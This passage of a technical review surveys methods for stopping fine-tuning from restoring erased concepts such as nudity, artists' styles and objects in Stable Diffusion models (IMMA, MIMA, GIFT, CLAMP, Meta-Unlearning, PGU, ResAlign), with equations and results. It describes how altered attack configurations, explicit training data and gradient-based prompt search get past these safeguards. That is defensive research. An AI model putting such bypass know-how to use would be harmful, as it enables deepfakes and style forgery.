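As formulas, with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for the two step sizes, the inner and outer steps are

$$\phi^{i}=\phi^{i-1}-\beta\,\nabla_{\phi}L_{\mathcal{A}}(x_A,c';\theta^{i-1},\phi^{i-1}),\qquad\theta^{i}=\theta^{i-1}+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}L_{\mathcal{A}}(x_I,c';\theta^{i-1},\phi^{i}).$$

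Carrying $\phi$ over from one round to the next builds a stronger attack over hundreds of rounds than a single step from scratch, which would be weak. When Zheng and Yeh restarted $\phi$ every round, or left out the copying, DreamBooth could still learn the target concept.

Simply raising the loss on the harmful pictures, without simulating an attack, ruined the model when Zheng and Yeh tried it with pictures of a wooden pot. When they then used DreamBooth to teach the model an unrelated purse, the images were poor. This is probably because squared error has no upper limit, and the easiest way to raise it is to damage weights that every picture depends on.

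IMMA looks for a change to the weights that keeps the loss high after an attacker's fine-tuning step. Suppose one change raises the loss from 0.1 to 5, but a step of fine-tuning brings it back to 0.1. Another change raises it only to 0.3, but it stays at 0.3 after the step. Maximizing the loss before fine-tuning would favor the first change, which does great damage but gives no protection. IMMA would favor the second because its loss is higher after the step.

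### What IMMA blocked, and what it cost

Zheng and Yeh's main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. For each object, they started with a model from which ESD had removed it. They immunized the model with 20 pictures of the object and attacked it with 20 others. They then used a classifier to check for the object in 500 generated images.

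After erasure, the classifier found the target in 1.3% of images on average. Three epochs of LoRA training (three passes through the 20 pictures) raised this to 45.5%. With IMMA, the same training raised it to only 2.2%. The protection was uneven but substantial for nearly every object. Parachutes returned in 91% of images without IMMA and in none with it, while churches still returned in 12% of images with IMMA. The cassette player hardly returned even without IMMA, so that case shows little about the protection.

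Immunizing a model against one object also reduced its accuracy on the nine others, from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, a loss of almost a third. When the protected object was a garbage truck, accuracy on the others fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation.

For painters' styles they report the similarity gap ratio, which later papers also use:

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{M(\text{without protection})-M(\text{with protection})}{M(\text{without protection})}\times100 .$$

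$M$ is the similarity between reference pictures of the concept and the images the model generates after the attack. If an unprotected model reaches 0.80 and a protected one 0.60, the ratio is 25%. A negative ratio means the attack worked better on the protected model. Across eight artists, the ratio was between 16% and 31% when measured with LPIPS, and between 1% and 9% with CLIP. A small ratio can still reflect a visible difference, because even two unrelated paintings score well above zero on CLIP. In a viewer study, all 30 people found the unprotected model's pictures closer to the references.

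The nudity test gave a weaker result. Zheng and Yeh started from a model with nudity erased and used 50 explicit images for the attack and another 50 for the immunization. After the attack, the model without IMMA produced about 40% as many NudeNet detections as the original Stable Diffusion, and the model with IMMA produced about 20% as many. An attacker can make up for that halving by generating a few more images and picking out the explicit ones.

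In the tests so far, the attacker restores a concept the base model could once generate. Personalization can also add a subject that was not in the model's training data, and the results for such subjects depended on the attack. Zheng and Yeh tested ten subjects, such as a particular castle, chair or motorbike, with four to six photographs of each.

| Attack | Average gap, CLIP | Average gap, DINO | Worst subject, DINO |
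|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 9.1% | 36.6% | 7.0% |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.6% | 27.7% | 0.5% |
| DreamBooth | 2.3% | 12.0% | −14.7% |

The ratio was negative against DreamBooth for two of the ten subjects, the chair and the lighthouse. The order of the table fits what each attack can change. Textual Inversion trains one vector and cannot change the immunized layers. DreamBooth trained the whole network in this test, including layers that IMMA had not modified, so it had more ways to get around the immunization. This is a serious gap in the protection because DreamBooth is a standard way to copy a particular subject.

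Zheng and Yeh also checked whether the immunized model could still learn other subjects. Their measure compares how much immunization alters pictures of other subjects with how much it alters pictures of the target. It was positive throughout, which means only that the pictures of other subjects changed less than those of the target.

### Several concepts at once

IMMA protects against one concept, but a developer would want to cover many. In *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, Zheng and Yeh (2024) ran it repeatedly to immunize a model against a car, then a castle, then a guitar, but each run also made the model worse at learning unrelated subjects. Their alternative, MIMA, immunizes the model against all the concepts in the same round.

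Each round starts with one inner step per concept, always from the same weights. With three concepts, this produces three slightly different models. But the developer can release only one, and the outer step needs a single model whose loss it can raise. MIMA therefore merges them. For the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values, it solves

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\lVert C_{\text{reg}}\varphi-C_{\text{reg}}W^{p}\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\varphi=O^{*}.$$

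The rows of $C$ are the text vectors of the harmful concepts, and $O^{*}$ holds the output that each adapted model gives for its own concept. The merged matrix $\varphi$ must reproduce those outputs exactly, while its outputs on a set of harmless captions, $C_{\text{reg}}$, should stay as close as possible to those of the original matrix $W^{p}$. MIMA averages all the other weights.

The solution has a closed form, so the developer can calculate how a small change in the starting weights would affect the merged model. The outer step uses this calculation to change the starting weights in the direction that raises the merged model's loss on all the concepts together. The inner steps use the ordinary diffusion training loss, so the developer does not have to guess which adaptation method the attacker will choose.

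Zheng and Yeh erased sets of three objects with UCE and attacked with LoRA. The figures below are averages over three such sets. The joint baseline runs IMMA once on the pooled pictures of all three objects in a set.

| | Target objects recognized | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 1.9% | 81.7% |
| After the attack, no immunization | 39.0% | not given |
| After the attack, joint IMMA | 15.6% | 83.9% |
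| After the attack, MIMA | 1.4% | 77.1% |

UCE's stability under harmless fine-tuning did not carry over to this attack, which brought many of the erased objects back.

MIMA stopped this and reduced accuracy on other objects by less than five points, compared with 21 points for IMMA in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the two tests started from different erasure methods. Protection was weaker for personalized subjects. For sets of two or three subjects, the gap ratio averaged over four adaptation methods was between 14% and 29% with DINO and between 3% and 8% with CLIP. Zheng and Yeh took these measurements after 40 training steps, a very short attack.

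### GIFT and the layers inside the network

IMMA and MIMA measure success by the model's output, but earlier layers can still represent the concept well, as experiments on erasure have shown. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) present *GIFT* as a gentler successor to IMMA that also aims to destroy this internal representation.

Its immunization loss has two terms. One is the ordinary diffusion loss on harmful pictures with its sign reversed, so that minimizing the term makes the model predict noise badly on them. The other comes from *Representation Noising* (2024), a defence for language models. For each layer $j$ of the U-Net, take the values $z^{(j)}$ that the layer produces for a harmful picture, and draw random noise $\epsilon^{(j)}$ with the same mean and variance. Then push the layer's values toward the noise:

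$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_m,c_m,t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]+\beta\sum_{j}\text{MSE}\left(z^{(j)},\epsilon^{(j)}\right).$$

Here $x_m$ and $c_m$ are a harmful picture and its caption, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the noise term. The justification is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A network computes its output from its intermediate layers, so the output cannot contain more information about the input than those layers do. Removing the information from the layers therefore removes it from the output too. Spoiling only the output may leave the information in the layers, where fine-tuning can use it.

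GIFT alternates this loss with a prior-preservation loss, the normal training loss on safe pictures. Abdalla and colleagues call the scheme bi-level, as in IMMA, but its inner step trains on safe content, while IMMA's imitates the attacker. Because GIFT doesn't simulate an attack, the developer doesn't have to choose one to defend against, but immunization includes no check of whether the damage would survive even a single step of harmful training.

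Abdalla and colleagues argue that the alternation does more than adding the two losses would. If $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the preservation loss and $\mathcal{L}_I$ the immunization loss, a step on each changes the cross-attention weights $\psi$ to approximately

$$\psi-\alpha_P\nabla\mathcal{L}_P-\alpha_I\nabla\mathcal{L}_I+\alpha_P\alpha_I\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_I\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P .$$

According to the paper, the last term keeps the immunization from undoing the preservation. However, a similar term appears whenever training alternates between two losses, and this one contains the product of two small step sizes. The derivation does not show that the term accounts for much of the result.

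To compare the three approaches, Abdalla and colleagues trained each version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style and asked it for a painting of a cat. The model with only ESD erasure had relearned the style by step 100, while the IMMA model kept producing noise. GIFT blocked the style until about step 600, after which the images began to resemble the training pictures but did not show a cat.

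This offers some protection against a forger who wants new subjects in a painter's style, since a model that can only repeat pictures the forger already has is of little use. The painter may still object to near-copies of existing works.

On 26 personalized objects, GIFT suppressed the protected object somewhat less than IMMA did, but its pictures of safe subjects scored close to those of the unprotected model, while IMMA's scored much lower. In the nudity comparison, sample images at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps show that GIFT resisted training on explicit content and could still learn safe subjects. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless landscape prompt improved both the resistance and the learning of safe subjects, but Abdalla and colleagues don't explain why.

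In the same comparison, ESD and IMMA together failed to keep out explicit content and also spoiled the learning of safe content. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and Yeh's result, where the combination halved the nudity. The two studies used different images, base models and training lengths, and it is not yet known which difference mattered.

### Delay, or a lasting barrier

A protection that holds to step 600 is a delay, and a very simple model shows how much a test's length affects its verdict. Let the model have one weight $w$, and let the harmful training loss be a parabola with its lowest point at $w^{*}$. Gradient descent on a parabola removes a fixed share of the remaining distance at every step. If immunization has cut that share to 1%, then after $t$ steps

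$$|w_t-w^{*}|=0.99^{t}\,|w_0-w^{*}| .$$

After 10 steps 90% of the distance remains, after 100 it is 37%, and after 1,000 about 0.004%. Researchers would therefore report a strong defence if they stopped at step 10 but none if they stopped at step 1,000.

Delaying an attacker may still be useful. *Representation Noising* defines a viable defence as one that forces the attacker to take more training steps than their time or computing power allows, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) also bases its criteria on the attacker's training budget. Both papers concern language models, whose training can be expensive, while image personalization takes little time or computing power. A tenfold delay would stretch DreamBooth's five minutes to 50, and a hundredfold delay to about eight hours. That might deter a teenager with a grudge against a classmate, but it would not stop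 someone who sells such adapters, and one person who finishes the training can share the file with everybody else.

A paper by Zheng and three co-authors at ICML 2025 gave the idea of delay a mathematical basis. It uses the condition number $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the loss. For a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

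$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^{*}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the harmful optimum. The method makes $\kappa$ large for the harmful task and keeps the original task well behaved. With $\kappa=100$ the factor per step is 0.99, as in the parabola, though here it applies to the squared distance.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the formula gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so a large $\kappa$ does not guarantee slow training. A valley may be steep in one direction and almost flat in another, which makes $\kappa$ large, but training still reaches the harmful optimum quickly if it lies in the steep direction. They conclude that slow training also requires a plateau, meaning small gradients around the released weights, and they test this on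 language models. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* likewise warns that protection from the condition number may not last.

The condition-number method has mainly been used on image classifiers rather than generators, and its effect there is often small. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained protected and unprotected classifiers to recognize 102 kinds of flower, which stood in for a harmful task. The protected classifier averaged 71.2% accuracy during training, compared with 75.2% for the unprotected one. On a harder task, recognizing car models, the gap was proportionally larger, with the protected classifier averaging 7.8% and the unprotected one 11.7%.

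In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (CVPR 2026), Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues present CLAMP, which aims to block harmful fine-tuning however long the attacker trains. They object that earlier methods simulate only a few training steps, whereas real users run thousands. CLAMP shapes the weights so that harmful training contracts, meaning each update is smaller than the one before. It also penalizes curvature along harmful directions, using an estimate that avoids computing the enormous matrix of second derivatives.

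Contraction allows a bound that reaches beyond the simulated steps. If the first update has length $s$ and every later one is at most $q$ times as long as its predecessor, with $q<1$, the weights can never move further than

$$s+qs+q^2s+\dots=\frac{s}{1-q}.$$

With $s=1$ and $q=0.9$, the limit is 10, however many steps the attacker trains for. Shrinking updates protect the model only if this limit falls short of the weights that the attacker wants. In the parabola above, each update is 0.99 times as long as the last, but the attacker still reaches those weights, because the first update covers 1% of the distance and all the updates together cover $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, or 100%. Sarker and colleagues also describe the contraction as local, so it may fail if training takes the weights out of the region in which it holds.

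Li and colleagues compared CLAMP with IMMA on image generation, using five artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLAMP gave stronger protection when the attack matched the one the developer had simulated. Its gap ratio averaged 29.5% across the five artists, against 20.0% for IMMA, and ranged from 18% for Van Gogh to 40% for the illustrator Tyler Edlin.

### When the attacker does something else

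An attacker does not have to train the way the developer simulated. Early results are somewhat reassuring. In Zheng and Yeh's sample images, IMMA still worked when they immunized against DreamBooth and attacked with Textual Inversion, and vice versa. GIFT, which simulates no attack, also resisted LoRA. However, these tests changed the fine-tuning method and left many other choices the same.

Li and colleagues varied the training data, the training configuration and the weights from which the attack starts, one at a time. The table gives the average gap ratio for the largest change of each kind they tested. The MIMA figures come from four groups of artists, and in the data column they cover only a change of captions.

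| Method | Attack as simulated | Different data | Different configuration | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| CLAMP | 29.5% | 15.5% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| MIMA | 20.8% | 8.2% | −5.3% | not tested |

All of these changes weakened the protection, and with a different configuration the attack worked slightly better on the model immunized with MIMA than on the unimmunized one. A different configuration also weakened the condition-number method's protection of classifiers, cutting the gap from 5.6% to 0.9% on the flowers and from 35.6% to 10.1% on the car models.

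When the attack configuration changed, the similarity that an unprotected model reached hardly moved, while that of the protected models rose for every artist. The altered attacks were therefore better at evading the protection rather than stronger in general. This supports the diagnosis of Li and colleagues that the methods overfit to the attack they simulate.

A developer might respond by simulating more kinds of attack. Li and colleagues tried this with IMMA, using five captions per artist during immunization instead of the usual one. An attack with unexpected captions still cut the gap ratio to 8.8% on average, about the same as the 9.1% with a single caption. Immunizing against the attacker's exact training configuration did not restore the protection either, leaving gap ratios of 6.0% for IMMA and 14.7% for CLAMP. Some defences simulate much longer attacks, as a later section describes,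 but real attacks can differ in other ways too.

The results are worse for some artists than for others. CLAMP kept a gap ratio of at least 17% for the painter Kelly McKernan in every experiment in the table, and 32% when only the data changed. Repeated runs often differed by several points, so small differences between cells mean little. Chris Thomas worked on both CLAMP and the critical paper, so CLAMP is unlikely to have been tested carelessly.

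The larger uncertainty is how well immunization works beyond the cases tested. Li and colleagues' image-generation tests cover artistic styles but not nudity or faces. The reference pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, as they did in Zheng and Yeh's tests of relearning, so the attacks mostly restored what the base model could once draw. These results don't show how well immunization works against fine-tuning on somebody's family photographs, and the castles and chairs used in the personalization tests are a poor guide to that.

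### Older models and unlisted concepts

Even a perfect immunization would protect only the copies of a model that have it. Zheng and Yeh downloaded the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a public page for their MIMA experiments, and an attacker can do the same instead of trying to fine-tune immunized weights.

The best reply is that models become dated. An attacker who wants the quality of the newest generator has to use the newest weights, so protecting each new release would become more valuable as older models fall behind. This is plausible for commercial imitation of an illustrator, because clients notice bad hands and garbled detail. It is much less plausible for sexual deepfakes, because a picture from a 2022 model can humiliate someone if their face is recognizable, and the face will still be recognizable in five years.

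If one developer immunizes its model and a rival publishes an equally good one without protection, attackers will use the rival's, and the first developer's honest users will be left with any loss of accuracy from immunization. IMMA, MIMA's merging step and GIFT's immunization loss rely on separate cross-attention layers, so none of them carries over directly to newer models such as FLUX. CLAMP is less tied to one design, and its principle has also been applied to classifiers and language models.

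Like IMMA, the later methods need pictures of each concept, which rules out protecting private individuals one by one. MIMA's largest sets contained three concepts, while IMMA's main tests and GIFT dealt with one at a time. Abdalla and colleagues concede that representative collections of unsafe pictures may be hard to assemble in practice.

The merging step limits the length of the concept list more than computing time does. A round of MIMA with three concepts takes about 2.6 seconds on one data-centre processor, so 500 rounds take about 22 minutes. Merging, however, requires one matrix to reproduce given outputs for every token of every harmful concept. This is generally possible only if there are no more tokens than entries in a text vector, which has 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A list of thousands of artists would exceed that limit, and the developer would have to use an approximate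 merge, which nobody has tested.

Immunizing against a broad category avoids the need for a list. A model that could not learn nudity could not be used to make explicit deepfakes of anyone, including people the developer has never heard of. This is the most attractive use of the technique, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of one test in which IMMA halved the detections and GIFT's comparison on a few dozen pictures. A broad category also overlaps with more of what the model should keep. Abdalla and colleagues warn that GIFT can harm safe content that looks similar to the unsafe kind, which for nudity would include swimwear, medical illustrations and many paintings and sculptures.

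## Erasure trained to survive later fine-tuning

Model immunization is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to misuse it. Most users only want to add a pet, a product or a drawing style, and *Safety Alignment Backfires* points out that they often don't know such training can erode a model's safety. For these users, it may be enough to have an erased model that they can keep fine-tuning on harmless pictures without nudity or violence coming back. Resistance to deliberate relearning would be a bonus.

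### Meta-Unlearning

Gao and five co-authors presented Meta-Unlearning at the ICCV conference in 2025. To deter relearning, it aims to make related harmless concepts degrade if someone trains the model on the erased concept. In a model with nudity erased, for instance, relearning nudity might spoil how the model draws skin, which would also spoil the nudity.

Boheng Li and colleagues, a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested IMMA and CLAMP, describe the training objective as having two parts. One penalizes the size of the gradient that harmful training would follow. The other makes that gradient conflict with the gradient of benign training. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell_h$ on harmful pictures, and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $\ell_b$ on related harmless ones. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful pictures changes the two losses by about

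$$\Delta\ell_h\approx-\eta\lVert g_h\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta\ell_b\approx-\eta\,g_b^{T}g_h .$$

A short $g_h$ makes relearning slow. A negative $g_b^{T}g_h$ makes the harmless loss rise while the harmful loss falls. With $\eta=0.1$ and a product of −0.5, the harmless loss rises by 0.05. The two parts partly conflict, because a very short $g_h$ also makes the product small, so a model that relearns very slowly at first will also degrade very slowly at first.

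Aladawi and colleagues object that this self-destruction cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate fine-tuning. The formula partly supports this, since the damage depends only on the direction of the training step. A swimwear company that fine-tunes the model on its catalogue could also end up with a worse model if the training moves the weights in a similar direction to malicious fine-tuning.

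### Projected gradient unlearning

Aladawi and colleagues' defence, projected gradient unlearning (PGU), hardens a model after another method has erased the concept. The developer lists concepts to keep that look like the erased one, such as pearls, marbles and eggs when erasing golf balls. PGU runs prompts for these concepts through the U-Net and records the input $r$ that each layer receives. For each layer, it finds the main directions in which these inputs vary and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them.

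It then trains the model for another 100 steps. If ESD did the erasing, this training continues with ESD's objective. From each update $G$ to a weight matrix $W$, PGU removes the part that lies in the retained directions:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,G(I-P),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $I$ the identity matrix. If $r$ lies entirely in the retained directions, then $Pr=r$, so $W'r=Wr$ and the layer responds to that input exactly as before.

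The constraint therefore applies only to the developer's own hardening steps, not to any later fine-tuning. Aladawi and colleagues write that the projection guarantees that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but nothing in their algorithm enforces this. In their own tests, the erased golf ball still reappeared.

The method may still help for a simpler reason. When a layer computes $Wr$, training on the input $r$ changes $W$ only along the direction of $r$. Fine-tuning on pictures that resemble the retain concepts would therefore mostly change $W$ along those concepts' directions, whereas the hardening changed it along other directions.

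To compare the two defences, Aladawi and colleagues applied both to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with ESD-u. They fine-tuned each model on ten harmless concepts in turn and checked for the erased concept after every 50 images. They used George and colleagues' criteria to judge whether it had returned, including the 30% detection threshold.

| | ESD-u alone | With Meta-Unlearning | With PGU |
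|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style returned at | check 6 | check 7 | never |
| Van Gogh, highest detection rate | 71.4% | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Golf ball returned at | check 1 | never | check 4 |
| Golf ball, highest detection rate | 75.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Time to apply the defence | – | about 2 hours | about 6 minutes |

PGU delayed the golf ball's return from 50 fine-tuning images to 200, but only to 100 when the retain concepts were other sports balls. Van Gogh's style is reported as never returning under PGU, but the result was close, with PGU finishing just below the 30% threshold and Meta-Unlearning just above it. The PGU result also comes from the best of four settings, and the style returned at the eighth check with two of the others.

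The other erasure methods benefited less. After ESD-x, the golf ball returned at the fourth check in every setting, with or without PGU. UCE had failed to erase the golf ball, which appeared in 95% of images with or without PGU. Aladawi and colleagues recommend PGU by default, with Meta-Unlearning added for objects. That advice is based on tests of one style and one object, but PGU takes little enough compute for a developer to try anyway.

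### How ResAlign anticipates fine-tuning

Li and colleagues presented ResAlign at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They suspect that ordinary erasure is fragile because it makes the model safe only at its current weights, while slightly different weights nearby may be unsafe. Their objective also covers the weights that a user is likely to reach:

$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right].$$

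$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the ordinary training loss on explicit pictures with its sign reversed, so a low value means the model is bad at drawing them. $R$ keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the model's weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, and the bracket is the harmfulness the model regains in that round. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

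Simulating the fine-tuning is easy enough. The difficulty is to work out how a small change in the released weights would change the fine-tuned ones. An exact answer means going back through every training step, with all the intermediate models and their second derivatives in memory. ResAlign avoids this by treating the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a single problem:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

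Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the loss on the user's pictures. The squared term keeps the solution near the starting point $\theta$, and a larger $\gamma$ lets it move further away. The minimum of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is the Moreau envelope of the loss. The approximation is reasonable because fine-tuning is usually short and leaves the weights close to $\theta$.

With a single weight, the gradient takes a few lines to derive. At the minimum, the slope of the expression is zero:

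$$L_{\text{FT}}'(\theta_{\text{FT}})+\frac{\theta_{\text{FT}}-\theta}{\gamma}=0 .$$

Now move $\theta$ slightly. Write $h=L_{\text{FT}}''(\theta_{\text{FT}})$ for the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at the fine-tuned weight. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$h\,\frac{d\theta_{\text{FT}}}{d\theta}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{d\theta_{\text{FT}}}{d\theta}-1\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta_{\text{FT}}}{d\theta}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma h}.$$

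Let $g=L_{\text{harm}}'(\theta_{\text{FT}})$ be the slope of the harmful loss at the same point. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})=\frac{g}{1+\gamma h}.$$

If the fine-tuning loss curves sharply, $h$ is large and the gradient is small. Fine-tuning then ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts, so changing the released weight achieves little. If the loss is almost straight, $h$ is near zero and the gradient is essentially $g$. According to Li and colleagues, IMMA and Meta-Unlearning in effect always use $g$ as the gradient.

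In a real model, $h$ becomes an enormous matrix, which nobody would want to invert. ResAlign instead repeats a simple update five times, starting from $x_0=0$. For one weight it is

$$x_{k+1}=g-\gamma h\,x_k .$$

With $g=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $h=0.5$, the exact answer is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33, and the updates give 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375. If the updates converge, their limit satisfies $x=g-\gamma hx$, which gives the formula above for any $\gamma$. The first public version of the paper appears to have printed an update that was right only for $\gamma=1$. The later version corrects it and states that $\gamma$ was 1, so the error should not affect the main results. The updates converge only if $\gamma h$ lies between −1 and 1, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues found training less stable with larger $\gamma$.

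A developer does not know what users will train on, or how. ResAlign therefore draws a new combination of pictures, training length, learning rate, loss and optimizer for each simulated fine-tuning run, and switches between LoRA and training all the weights. The pictures include both explicit and harmless ones. By default, ResAlign averages the gradients from three simulations before each change to the model. The process takes about an hour on one data-centre processor.

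### ResAlign after harmless fine-tuning

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and sexual content. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on pictures of people and art styles from the DreamBench++ collection, or on pictures from DiffusionDB that users had generated. They then ran 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual images and measured the share of outputs in which NudeNet found nudity. For unmodified Stable Diffusion, the share was 36.0%.

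| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| Receler | 6.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% | not given |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | not given |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5% | 13.2% | not given |
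| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3% | 15.2% | not given |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

SafeGen trains the model to blur explicit pictures, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to withstand hostile prompts. LCFDSD, from Pan and colleagues, separates clean and harmful pictures inside the model. Its figures are for the better of its two versions, and comparing its FID with the unmodified model's 16.9 shows how much it reduced image quality.

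ResAlign did best in every column that measures nudity, although nudity still rose from almost nothing to 6.9%. Surprisingly, RECE did slightly better than IMMA and clearly better than Meta-Unlearning, even though, like UCE, it calculates its edit directly and has no special provision for later fine-tuning. This is consistent with UCE's good record under harmless fine-tuning, and it suggests that methods that simulate an attack don't necessarily do better than a well-chosen ordinary erasure. Meta-Unlearning was also slow to train, taking about 12 hours in Li and colleagues' tests. Aladawi and colleagues had reported two hours, so the training time seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

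ResAlign's lead looks smaller with a second detector, run on 200 other prompts. After the models were fine-tuned on DiffusionDB, this detector flagged 5.5% of ResAlign's images and 8.2% of ESD's, compared with 18.5% for unmodified Stable Diffusion. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the gap was wider, at 0.5% and 4.7%. Every method did worse after DiffusionDB, possibly because that dataset reflects whatever its users asked for, while the publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that it contains no explicit images.

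With ResAlign, the share of images with nudity never exceeded 1.8% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ or 6.9% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, across a 200-fold range of learning rates. Li and colleagues also applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models. After LoRA training on DiffusionDB, between 5.9% and 8.7% of these models' images contained nudity. All of these models are U-Nets, so the tests do not cover transformers such as FLUX.

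Personalization still worked too. DreamBooth training on five pictures of a dog produced a DINO similarity of 0.861, compared with 0.876 on the original model, and nudity stayed at 0.2%. Human faces lost a little more likeness, and their CLIP similarity to the reference pictures fell from 0.611 to 0.583.

Most of this resilience seems to come from varying the simulations. In a test that added ResAlign's components one at a time, the nudity rate after DreamBench++ training was 22.7% with none of them and 18.3% with the new gradient. Varying the simulated data lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the training settings lowered it to 1.9%. The test did not include varied data without the new gradient, so the gradient may matter more in combination than alone. Still, a developer who wants a simple improvement to an existing method should probably start by varying the simulated data.

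In the immunization tests, varying the captions hardly helped IMMA. ResAlign varies much more than captions, and most of the users who fine-tune its models are not trying to get around the protection. Still, it protects less well against a training method left out of its simulations. When ResAlign simulated only full training, nudity rose to 8.4% after LoRA training, and when it simulated only LoRA, nudity rose to 9.6% after full training. When it simulated both, the figures were 5.1% after LoRA training and 3.0% after full training.

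The choice of erasure loss also matters. ResAlign reverses the training loss, which can turn the response to an unsafe prompt into a distorted mosaic, and sometimes the response to a harmless but related prompt too. When Li and colleagues used ESD's loss instead, which leaves meaningful pictures, nudity rose from 6.1% to 11.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. With ESD alone, it had risen from 6.8% to 22.1%. The two tests used different kinds of fine-tuning, but they suggest that ResAlign's extra term cuts the rise by more than half, from about 15 percentage points to 6, and that ResAlign's very low figures are due in good part to its harsher loss.

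### Contaminated data and deliberate attacks

Users' datasets sometimes include explicit pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced growing shares of the harmless pictures with explicit ones, nudity increased for every method. Once a fifth or more of the pictures were explicit, most models other than ResAlign came close to the level of unmodified Stable Diffusion. ResAlign stayed well below them at every share.

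They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The first added a training term that pushed the weights away from the released ones, to try to escape the protected region. With harmless data, nudity rose to about 3% after DreamBench++ and 5% after DiffusionDB, much as it had with ordinary fine-tuning. With explicit data, nudity reached 24%. The second attack moved gradually from harmless pictures to explicit ones, and most of the increase came in the final, fully explicit stage.

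Li and colleagues conclude that simple changes of this kind do not get around ResAlign unless the attacker has enough harmful data. For nudity, that much data is not hard to get. A rate of 24% is two thirds of what unmodified Stable Diffusion produced, so ResAlign, like IMMA, hardly hinders someone who can pick out the explicit images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can treat the erased content as a new subject to learn, and they doubt that perfect resistance is possible because diffusion models learn so well from a few examples.

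Some of the erased knowledge also appears to survive in the weights. An attack that uses the model's gradients to search for prompts succeeded in 34% of cases against ResAlign, compared with 83% against ESD. Combining ResAlign with AdvUnlearn cut the success rate to 8%.

### Flat regions and badly conditioned training

To explain why ResAlign works, Li and colleagues treat harmless fine-tuning as a small random shift $\xi$ in the weights. For one weight, the average change in the harmful loss is then about

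$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{harm}}''(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

The slope cancels out because shifts in both directions are equally likely. Only the curvature remains, which with many weights is the sum of the curvatures in all directions (the trace). With a typical shift of 0.1, a curvature of 10 raises the harmful loss by 0.05, and a curvature of 1 raises it by only 0.005. Penalizing regained harmfulness should therefore move the model into a flat region, where small shifts barely change the harmful loss.

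The argument has two weak points. A small sum of curvatures does not guarantee flatness, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because curvatures of +100 and −100 add up to zero. More importantly, fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. An attacker deliberately moves them along the slope of the harmful loss, and even a harmless user may do so if, as Suriyakumar and colleagues argue, their pictures overlap with the erased concept. In both cases the slope's effect no longer averages out. The explanation therefore fits best when the fine-tuning data have little to do with the erased concept.

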